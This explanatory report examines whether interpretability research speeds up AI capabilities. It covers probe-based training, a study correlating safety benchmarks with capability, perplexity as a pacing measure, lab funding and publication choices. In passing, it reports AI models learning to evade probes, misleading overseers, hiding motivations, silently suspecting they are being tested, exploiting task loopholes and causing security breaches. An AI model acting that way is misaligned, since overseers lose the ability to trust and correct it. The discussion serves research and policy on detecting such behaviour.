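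### What could change at the frontier

The largest model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and most have between 7 billion and 32 billion. Frontier developers also train for much longer and on many goals at once, so a model has more opportunities to learn to evade a probe. Bigger models might represent concepts more clearly, which would make the tools work better, or they might be better at exploiting the tools' mistakes. Small experiments can't show which effect will be larger.

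It is also unclear how soon frontier labs will try these methods. Nanda expects changes to their training systems to be difficult and expensive, and would be surprised to see the methods in frontier training soon. Another commenter thinks adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days. Some critics believe labs could soon get the methods from Goodfire, though Nanda doubts that selling to labs is its main plan. The commenters also note that an ordinary reward model is much like a probe, because it often computes its score from the last layer's activations. Labs have trained on such scores for years without any obvious disaster for interpretability.

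Hallucination is a convenient test case because someone can look up whether a cited court ruling exists. Deception is harder to test. Researchers can tell a model to lie and train a probe on the resulting activations, but the activations might be different when a model lies without being told to, and nobody has a reliable set of real examples to compare.

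## Attempts to measure the overlap between safety and capability research

Dan Hendrycks wanted to settle the argument by measurement. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which he co-wrote, checked whether popular safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. The title refers to passing off a gain in capabilities as a gain in safety.

### The safetywashing method

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, including MMLU, school maths and medical exam questions. It then worked in three steps:

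1. Put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescale every column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted mix of tests along which the models differ most. Statisticians call these weights the first principal component, *PC₁*, and each model's capability score is its entry in *B · PC₁*.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety test, and compute how well the two rankings agree.

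This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, for example, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only because two neighbours have swapped places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. The team scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, which means that a negative correlation is bad news about more capable models.

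For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. These are the main results for chat models:

| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
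| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

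About half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. The correlations with training compute were similar. Models that scored higher on ethical knowledge didn't behave better in the text games, and more capable models flattered users more.

Calibration shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. Suppose a model always states the same confidence *c* and is right a share *p* of the time. Its Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is

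(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only part of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. So Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to work on calibration holds up only if researchers use calibration error rather than the Brier score.

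All of these figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues think ANLI, a set of questions written to fool older language models, may once have measured something separate from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. They also found a 77.7% correlation for GPQA, whose makers hoped it would help research on supervising models that know more than people do. Prasad and colleagues have since used GPQA as a test of general ability.

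### Why a correlation doesn't give the effect of research

A larger training run tends to raise a model's scores on both TruthfulQA and MMLU, and that alone can produce a high correlation between the two. The correlation doesn't show that every method for making a model more truthful also makes it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika note, for example, that more accurate image classifiers are generally better at detecting unusual inputs, but that some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy.

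Resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation with capability, but someone who studies how models refuse requests might still come across an idea that speeds up training. Ren and colleagues' method would rightly classify the jailbreak test as a good safety test, but it can't detect that kind of spillover. It evaluates tests, not what people do with findings, which is what the dispute over interpretability is about.

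They didn't measure interpretability, either. They left out transparency, along with the detection of hidden triggers, because it had no well-established benchmarks. The field still hasn't agreed on any benchmarks. Barez and colleagues list benchmarking as an open problem in their 2026 survey and propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms.

Even a good benchmark would be hard to use to measure this overlap. Researchers could train the same kind of hallucination probe on 26 models and check whether it works better on the more capable ones. A high correlation would be welcome, since the probe would improve as models do, but it would not show whether publishing the probe helps anyone build a stronger model.

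### Asking papers to report their effect on capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal comes closer to measuring what matters, because it compares a model with and without a particular method. Researchers would report both the gain in safety and any change in scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. A cautious researcher would look for methods that leave those scores roughly unchanged. The paper also includes a worksheet for analysing the risks of researchers' own projects.

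Some interpretability papers already report the numbers this proposal requires. Prasad and colleagues ran four general tests on Gemma before and after their hallucination training, and both teams that studied preventative steering reported MMLU scores. They seem to have done so mainly to show that their methods don't damage the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika would treat a five-point rise on MMLU as a reason for caution, though most readers would welcome it. The same results can be used to check for capability gains, so following the proposal would take these teams very little extra work.

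The comparison can miss small effects, however. If a model answers 70% of a 500-question test correctly, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

or about two percentage points. A change of two or three points could therefore be luck, although giving both versions of the model the same questions reduces the noise. In the numerical model of ratio and date, a typical paper added half a percent to one year's capability work. No ordinary benchmark would pick that up, and a field could produce hundreds of such papers that all truthfully report no measurable externality.

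Ren and colleagues doubt that voluntary norms will hold for long. Early research on how well image classifiers handle corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work gradually moved away from them. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes one set of questions only as an ordinary question-answering comparison. Google DeepMind has reported results on that set as a safety measure, even though their correlation with capability is 76.8%. In research on detecting unusual inputs, however, researchers commonly hold the model fixed when comparing methods. Ren and colleagues would prefer to design tests whose scores can't rise with capability, and they want the makers of new safety tests to publish each test's correlation with capability.

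### The dispute over how to measure capability

Anyone who reports an effect on general capabilities has to choose a measure of them. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about a leading candidate.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He published OpenAI's own perplexity figures even though they help competitors, and he wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under his plan, labs would agree on limits and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

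Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, calculate that OpenAI's loss (the natural log of perplexity) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so the drop on other kinds of text may be larger or smaller.

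Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. His main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights two further concerns in Kaplan's post: a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

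The OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica points out, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, adds a case in which the two measures rank two models in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876 against about 0.90, but scored only 137 on the index.

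The choice of measure could determine whether an interpretability result appears to have any externality. The attention gate that the Qwen team tested lowers perplexity directly, so it would count under Pachocki's measure. Prasad and colleagues' probe reward works entirely after pretraining, so it would not affect pretraining loss even if the same method made a model much better at research or coding. An index of test scores could detect that improvement, but only if it included the right tests. Ren and colleagues' capability score could miss it because none of the score's 12 tests involves long tasks with tools.

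Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss per token of 0.69 and looks far more advanced.

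Developers could also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude, though subtler tricks might be hard to tell from honest changes in training. They still support Pachocki's proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, and think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every lab.

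These last two problems matter much less for judging research, because a team that tests one model with and without a method uses the same tokens both times and usually has no reason to cheat. Kaplan's objection still applies to this comparison, so a useful report would need to include both the loss and the results of a broad set of tests run after all training has finished.

### Counts of the labs' safety papers

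Two reviews have counted how much safety research the labs publish and on which topics. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included papers from the companies' websites, and preprints with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts and put each paper in a single category, which gave 80 papers:

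| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 24% |
| Robustness | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 11% |
| All other topics | 14% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, but the review gives the total number of interpretability papers as 19 in one place and 17 in another. The review doesn't cover unpublished work or research that companies shared in forms other than papers.

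*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) was much broader in scope. It added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, covered January 2020 to March 2025, and included work on bias, privacy and policy as well as technical safety. The researchers used a language model to help sort the papers and counted 1,178 on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies. After they divided credit for joint papers between institutions, this work made up 16% of the companies' research on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for it than any of the universities.

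Both counts end before most of the experiments that use interpretability in training, so the current shares may be quite different. The shares also depend on what people call safety research. Ren and colleagues complain that work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher often gets the label by default, and Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary. For example, the largest category in their count, human feedback, includes the training that made chatbots helpful enough to sell. Scores on the usual tests of whether people prefer a model's answers are also among those that rise most reliably with capability.

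## Whether safety research must be paid for by selling capable models

Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, and it also sells some of the world's most capable models. People who defend this combination often argue that the research depends on the sales:

1. Useful safety research needs full access to the most capable models.
2. Training these models costs billions of dollars.
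3. Only a company that sells capable models can raise that much.
4. So a lab that cares about safety has to sell capable models.

The first step comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains the company's strategy. Anthropic wrote that the need for safety research on frontier models was a major reason it existed. It wanted an organisation that could work with large models while putting safety first, and that could quickly build new safety methods into real systems. But it didn't argue that sales must pay for this, and it called for both public and private support for safety research. The second and third steps connect wanting to study frontier models with running a business that sells them.

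### Which findings needed a frontier model

Anthropic gave four reasons for working on the largest models:

- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only with large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
- Researchers need to know how problems and remedies change as models grow.
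- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

In a footnote, Anthropic added that API access, which lets outsiders send text to a model and get answers back, isn't enough. Interpretability researchers have to read and change a model's activations, so Anthropic concluded that it needed to develop models itself.

Anthropic's case made sense in March 2023, when open-weight models were far behind the best closed ones. The best open-weight models are now only months behind, so anyone with enough hardware can study the internals of a model more capable than any that existed then. This makes the first two reasons much weaker.

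Most of the interpretability findings that have led to better models or better detectors didn't need a frontier model. Xiao and colleagues explained attention sinks using Llama 2, Obeso and colleagues built a hallucination probe on Llama 3.3, and Goodfire used a 12-billion-parameter Google model to test probes as rewards. These models all have open weights. The evidence on induction heads was also strongest in small models.

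Some well-known findings did come from closed models. Anthropic found its 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei describes as a medium-sized commercial model, so even this work didn't use the largest model available. Outside companies can now apply similar tools to very big models. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.3 70B for its first product, and in February 2026 it published an article on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

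Amodei's own advice in 2025 also weakens the first step of the argument, at least for interpretability. He called the field a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because many parts of it don't need huge computing power. He particularly encouraged neuroscientists to join, since collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than collecting it from a brain.

Some researchers hope to learn about today's models from very old ones. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI, published a 26,000-word post about Inception v1, an early image-recognition model. One of its neurons responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cars and cats have in common, and that researchers have misread many such neurons as signs of a tangled network. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims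 AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), one researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year. Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models. If Cammarata is right, he made a major discovery on a model small enough to run on a laptop, though someone would still have to show that it holds for models thousands of times larger.

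Frontier access matters much more for auditing a particular new model. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Anyone checking an unreleased model this way needs access to that model and can't substitute an open-weight one.

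Auditors don't have to own the model, however. A developer can give them access, as OpenAI has begun to do with Goodfire and three other organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This access depends on the developer's goodwill, so a safety-minded lab with its own models has an advantage. The open-weight models that everyone else studies exist only because somebody, usually a company, paid to train them and chose to release them. So interpretability researchers benefit from commercial AI, but that doesn't mean they have to sell it themselves.

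### What training costs and who pays for it

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that training the best models still cost far less than big scientific projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so there was a lot of room for growth. Taxpayers paid for both projects, so the comparison also suggests that governments could have afforded a frontier model at the time.

Anthropic guessed that the computation used for the largest models would grow about a thousandfold over the next five years. If computation became five times cheaper over the same period, the largest training run would cost about 200 times as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so a run 200 times as expensive would cost more than $20 billion. Few donors could pay this even once, though a large government could. The second step of the argument is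 therefore sound for a lab that wants to stay at the frontier.

The third step is weaker because a company can get money from investors as well as from sales. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic had no customers yet, so investors paid for that work. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had also given money to reduce risks from AI. Investors who wanted to reduce those risks could help pay for one early model, but they probably couldn't have kept paying as costs grew.

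Anthropic still needed investors even after its sales grew rapidly. In September 2025 it said that its revenue had reached a rate of over $5 billion a year, up from about $1 billion at the start of that year. It also said it had raised $13 billion from investors, more than twice a year's revenue at the new rate. These figures are more than a year old, and both revenue and costs have probably grown a lot since. Investors who put in this much expect large profits eventually, so a lab that takes their money still has to build products people will buy.

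It is much harder to tell how much of the money reaches interpretability. Amodei writes that Anthropic is increasing its work on interpretability and wants it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but he gives no budget or headcount. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether interpretability takes a tenth of a lab's resources or a thousandth. Counting published papers would overstate its share, because labs publish safety work more freely than capability work.

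### Donors, governments and universities

People who don't sell models have funded safety research too, though on a much smaller scale:

| Source of money | Amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, for the National Deep Inference Fabric | $9 million | 2024 |
| Donors, to launch LawZero | about $30 million | 2025 |
| British government, for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | 2023 |
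| Investors in Goodfire's February 2026 round | $150 million | 2026 |
| Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 round | $13 billion | 2025 |

LawZero is a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. It launched with $30 million, less than a third of what GPT-4 cost. That was too little to train a frontier model, but it could pay for a lot of research on models that others have released. If each researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing, the money would support a hundred people for one year.

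An academic who can download a very large open-weight model may not have the machines to run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, runs such models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely, which ordinary APIs don't allow. For much interpretability research, a facility like this can replace a frontier lab at a tiny fraction of the price.

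Governments could do far more. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy fellow proposes three measures for the United States. The government would fund interpretability through grants, prizes and tax credits, with the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation among the funders. Federal agencies would sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to find and fix weaknesses in systems used for national security. When buying AI for high-stakes work, agencies would prefer systems that people can understand, for example by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

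Agencies could apply that preference only if they had a way to rank systems by how well people understand them. The fellow acknowledges that this is difficult now and suggests that the first two measures would help. They also suggest disclosure rules and standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would help agencies tell which companies take interpretability seriously.

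Public funding wouldn't necessarily keep interpretability separate from capabilities. The fellow's case to the government is largely that interpretability would let the United States adopt powerful AI sooner and more confidently, and so keep its lead. The memo recommends research that could update a model's outdated facts or remove memorised secrets without making it worse at other tasks. The military would probably value such improvements as much as any company would. However, a government doesn't need the research to produce a profit, so it can pay for audits that no customer wants.

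### The case for interpretability companies

Unlike Anthropic, Goodfire sells tools for understanding models rather than a frontier model of its own. Eric Ho, now Goodfire's chief executive, argued on LessWrong in December 2023 that for-profit organisations "could potentially scale far more quickly than a non-profit", according to Contrary Research, which analyses start-ups for investors. He added that they would draw on different funding, so safety work wouldn't have to compete for the same few donors. He expected companies that worked on short-term safety problems to end up well placed to deal with long-term ones.

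He was right that investors would pay. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, two months after its founding. It then raised $50 million in a round that included Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, and another $150 million in February 2026, five times LawZero's launch funding. Goodfire raised this total of $207 million without having to train a frontier model.

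In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's value in February. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, adds that the talks covered a possible partnership as well as an acquisition, and that Cammarata's work particularly interested Altman.

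This is some of the best evidence that a frontier lab will pay for interpretability because of a safety problem. OpenAI wanted to know why some of its AI systems were doing damage. But the price doesn't show which use OpenAI valued most, because Goodfire's staff and tools could help a lab investigate breaches, train better models or do both. Many organisations can now hire Goodfire, and an acquisition would make it part of a single frontier lab.

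Goodfire's revenue would be a better guide to demand than its valuation, but its February announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, gives no revenue figure. The published prices of its first product, Ember, suggest that this product alone couldn't justify the valuation. In 2025, Contrary Research listed a charge of $1.90 per million tokens for the largest model on offer and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer who used the full allowance day and night would have paid

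50,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 × $1.90 / 1,000,000 ≈ $50,000 a year

Goodfire would have needed 20,000 such customers to earn a billion dollars a year. It has since concentrated on closer partnerships with a few organisations, and the price list doesn't cover those. Its valuation mostly reflects what investors expect interpretability to become.

### What the customers pay for

Many of Ember's early uses had little to do with safety or general capabilities. Customers could find sarcastic posts in a large collection, or make a chatbot switch to detailed programming instructions when somebody asked for code. A related tool let people paint pictures by placing concepts directly in an image model's activations. Others used Ember for safety. At a 2024 event, more than 200 researchers used it to detect attacks on models and remove hazardous behaviour. Early partners, including the retailer Rakuten and the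 safety organisation Apollo Research, reported better scores on safety tests and faster checks for personal information.

By February 2026, the two main services Goodfire sold were designing models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. The second is easier to separate from general capabilities. For example, Goodfire studied a biological model built by Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The discovery benefits doctors and patients, and it doesn't require changing the model.

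Model design includes both monitoring models and improving them. Goodfire writes on its product page that the same internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable". It offers to find signs that a model needs more training or that information is getting stuck in one part of the network, and to help models learn from less data. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* also advertises about 30% more usable candidate materials from a model that received feedback based on its own internals.

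| What Goodfire offers | What the customer gains | Likely effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model in use | Early warning of unwanted behaviour | None |
| Training with probes | Fewer made-up facts at lower cost | Depends on the definition |
| Checks for training faults | A better model for the same money | Increase |
| Feedback for a materials model | More useful designs | Increase in one field |
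| Studying scientific models | New knowledge | None |

Commercial demand probably favours the uses of interpretability that improve models. A company that makes its model 5% better keeps most of the benefit as extra sales, but if it makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, almost all of the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. Economists would therefore expect companies to do too little of this safety work, just as they expect factories to spend too little on cleaning up smoke that drifts over other people's houses.

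Customers do receive some of the safety benefits. A bank that can explain its decisions can use AI for mortgages, and a lab that can trace a security breach can avoid another. Amodei also notes that organisations avoid opaque models in finance and other fields where a rare mistake could do great harm. Better understanding would let developers set firmer limits on those mistakes and sell to more of these customers. Rules, lawsuits and public incidents therefore increase demand for protective uses. The procurement preference that the Federation of American Scientists published would also increase it, because federal contracts would depend partly on how well people understand the system.

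Deception is a harder case because customers may never notice a model that misleads its overseers while doing good work for its users, whereas they notice invented citations and complain about them. A company selling interpretability tools could easily sell a hallucination detector. A detector for hidden goals would probably interest only the frontier labs, regulators and a few cautious buyers, unless an incident or a law made others want one.

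Amodei hopes to use commercial rivalry to get more interpretability research. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a unique advantage, and that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest in it too. This could increase the amount of research considerably. But companies that invest to win customers will tend to choose work that customers value, so rivalry will do less to fund research that only helps safety than to fund the field as a whole.

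### How large the safety share has to be

Even if a safety-minded lab has to sell capable models to fund its research, selling them still has to be worth doing. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, when it called for every effort to avoid safety research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It thought too much caution could be harmful too, because it would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

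The earlier numerical model, in which the world produces 100 units of capability work and 5 units of safety work a year, gives a rough idea of what is at stake. Suppose a new lab adds work to both sides, with a share *q* going to safety and the rest to capabilities. The model's rule was that extra work helps if the safety part is more than a twentieth of the capability part, so the lab helps when

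*q* > 0.05(1 − *q*)

This gives a threshold of about 4.8%, which is the share of all work that already goes to safety. A lab that puts a larger share than this into safety raises the overall share, even if most of its money goes into making stronger models.

Competition raises the threshold. If every unit of the new lab's capability work provokes rivals into producing *r* more, the condition becomes

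*q* > 0.05(1 + *r*)(1 − *q*)

If rivals add one extra unit for each of the lab's own, the safety share has to exceed 9.1%, and if they add three, it has to exceed 16.7%. In Strauss and colleagues' count, safety made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, which would be enough in the first case and slightly too little in the second. Safety's share of spending is probably much lower than its share of papers, since training runs are expensive and labs keep much of their capability work private.

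The numbers are only illustrative, but the funding argument depends heavily on a lab's actual safety budget. It can hold for a lab that spends 20% on safety and fail for one that spends 2%, even if their founders are equally sincere. A lab also adds much less safety work than it pays for if its researchers would otherwise have done nearly as much good at a university or a non-profit. People who care mainly about how many years are left before dangerous AI arrives wouldn't accept the trade at any of these shares.

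### Whether competition eats the safety gains

Selling models to pay for safety research could lead a lab to cut back on safety, because the lab then has customers to keep and investors to satisfy. If a rival releases a stronger model, the lab may lose both unless it responds quickly, so it has reasons to shorten tests and move computing power from research to products.

Anthropic's partial answer is that some safety work pays for itself. It defended reinforcement learning from human feedback as real safety research, although the technique also made chatbots much easier to sell. Later safety methods built on the technique. Anthropic also thought that developers might invest more in safety if alignment research could be shown to make models more valuable to people. Competition can then spread safety methods instead of discouraging them. This works well for methods that customers like, but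 it doesn't help with a long audit that delays a release or a finding that a profitable model isn't safe to use.

Amodei's argument about competition between countries shows how serious the problem is. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China partly to give democracies a lead they can "spend" on interpretability. With a lead of one or two years, he argues, they might develop something like a working brain scan of AI models before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached those systems at the same time, he thinks the pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

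The same reasoning applies to companies. If several American labs are only months apart, none of them can slow down for long without being overtaken, however far behind China is. A government could make them all slow down together, or the labs could try to agree on limits among themselves. A single lab can't solve the problem by selling more, because extra revenue lets it develop models faster without making the others slow down.

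### The call to leave and the case against Anthropic

In October 2026, Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies. This challenges the funding argument as it applies to individual researchers. A company can easily justify its business by pointing to the safety work it pays for, but its safety researchers could do at least some of that work elsewhere.

The argument against leaving the labs is that the most careful people would then have no influence over the most powerful systems. Only someone inside a lab can see a worrying result in an unreleased model and argue to colleagues for delay, and whoever takes over the job might be less worried. But leaving can make it harder for the lab to recruit, and it frees people to criticise the company in public without risking their jobs.

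Interpretability researchers are in a better position to leave AI labs than many of their colleagues. Someone who develops new probes or studies how models represent concepts can continue on open-weight models at a non-profit, a university or a company like Goodfire, but a researcher who audits unreleased models has to give up most of that work unless a lab invites them back as an outside assessor. Bengio's advice is therefore more persuasive for people who discover methods than for people who apply them to the newest systems. Employing a large share of the researchers who might leave would also take more money than LawZero started with.

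In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement aimed at Anthropic as a whole. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also point to Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Other critics say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't advance the frontier and would release only second-best models. An Anthropic employee, replying to a different critical essay, disputed many of its factual claims and disagreed with its author about whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy.

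Anthropic's early conduct was closer to what the funding argument requires. It held back the first Claude and released it publicly only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The need to study frontier models and pay for that work might justify staying close to the frontier, but it doesn't justify trying to be first. Anthropic needs a separate argument for that, such as that the world is safer if a careful company leads, or that a company without a leading model has no influence on laws and industry standards. Those claims may be right, but they need their own evidence, and they would apply even to a lab with unlimited donations.

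The commitment to pause matters because of what Anthropic promised to do if safety turned out to be impossible. In 2023 it described scenarios ranging from ones where existing methods are nearly enough to ones where nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. In the worst of these, it saw its role as gathering evidence of the danger, warning others and helping to stop the development of dangerous AI. It warned that such a world might look harmless until very powerful systems existed, and said it should always act as though it might be in one.

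A lab that depends on sales would be in a difficult position if its interpretability team found that evidence. It would have the best access to the model and the most credible experts, consistent with the first step of the funding argument. But it would also have to persuade its investors to give up their main source of profit while rivals were still selling models.

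## How labs decide which interpretability results to publish

When researchers at a frontier lab learn something about how its models work, the lab can publish everything, delay publication, tell a few trusted people or keep the result secret. The labs have said little about how they choose, so the best evidence is what they release. That evidence has a large gap, because withheld results usually leave no public record.

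### Anthropic

In its 2023 statement of core views, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. Its examples of such research were making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. It put mechanistic interpretability in a different category, alignment science.

Some results count as both interpretability and capabilities research. Anthropic's 2022 paper on induction heads was clearly interpretability research, but it also tested a change to attention, and the H3 and Hyena architectures drew on it. A rule that sorts research by subject would have allowed the whole paper to be published.

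Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote in comments on LessWrong that Anthropic doesn't treat any field as automatically safe to publish, and that it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. He has also said that Anthropic doesn't seek capability advances for their own sake. Another forum user pointed out that this still allows advances that bring some other benefit, such as a better competitive position. Anthropic hasn't listed the results it held back, so outsiders can't tell how often it decides not to publish.

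The interpretability team publishes a lot. In October 2025 alone, Anthropic released a paper on whether models can report on their own internal states, another on how a model handles a counting task, and a set of short updates. Its most useful release of 2026 may be the tool in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which turns activations into ordinary text. It uses three copies of the same language model:

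1. A frozen copy processes some text and supplies the activations.
2. A second copy receives the activations and writes an explanation of them.
3. A third copy reads only the explanation and tries to reconstruct the original activations.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. An explanation that leaves out something important should make the reconstruction worse, so the explanations become more informative.

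Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested without saying so in its answers. The explanations showed such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic also gave an auditor a small model trained to have a hidden motivation. The auditor identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, without seeing the training data, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

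Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models. Within about a month, Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, announced contributions to the project. But outsiders can't check the 16% and 26% figures because they don't have Claude's activations. Checks would be valuable, since Anthropic reports that the explanations sometimes include details that weren't in the text.

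A practical reason to withhold the autoencoders for Claude is that publishing them would come close to publishing Claude itself. Two of the three parts of each autoencoder are modified copies of the model it explains.

The tool can also help people build better products. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool's explanations helped Anthropic's researchers find the training data responsible. Any developer with the code can look for similar faults. Anthropic evidently thought the benefits of wider use outweighed this help to competitors, or that the help was small.

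In October 2026, Anthropic released another tool, the J++ lens, at a much earlier stage of research. It asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The tool improves on the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. The original lens averages the Jacobians from many positions in the training text:

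*J* = (*J₁* + … + *Jₙ*) / *n*

Some positions give very noisy results, which spoil the average. The J++ lens therefore groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix *Jₖ* to each group, and combines them with learned weights:

*J* = *w₁J₁* + … + *wₘJₘ*

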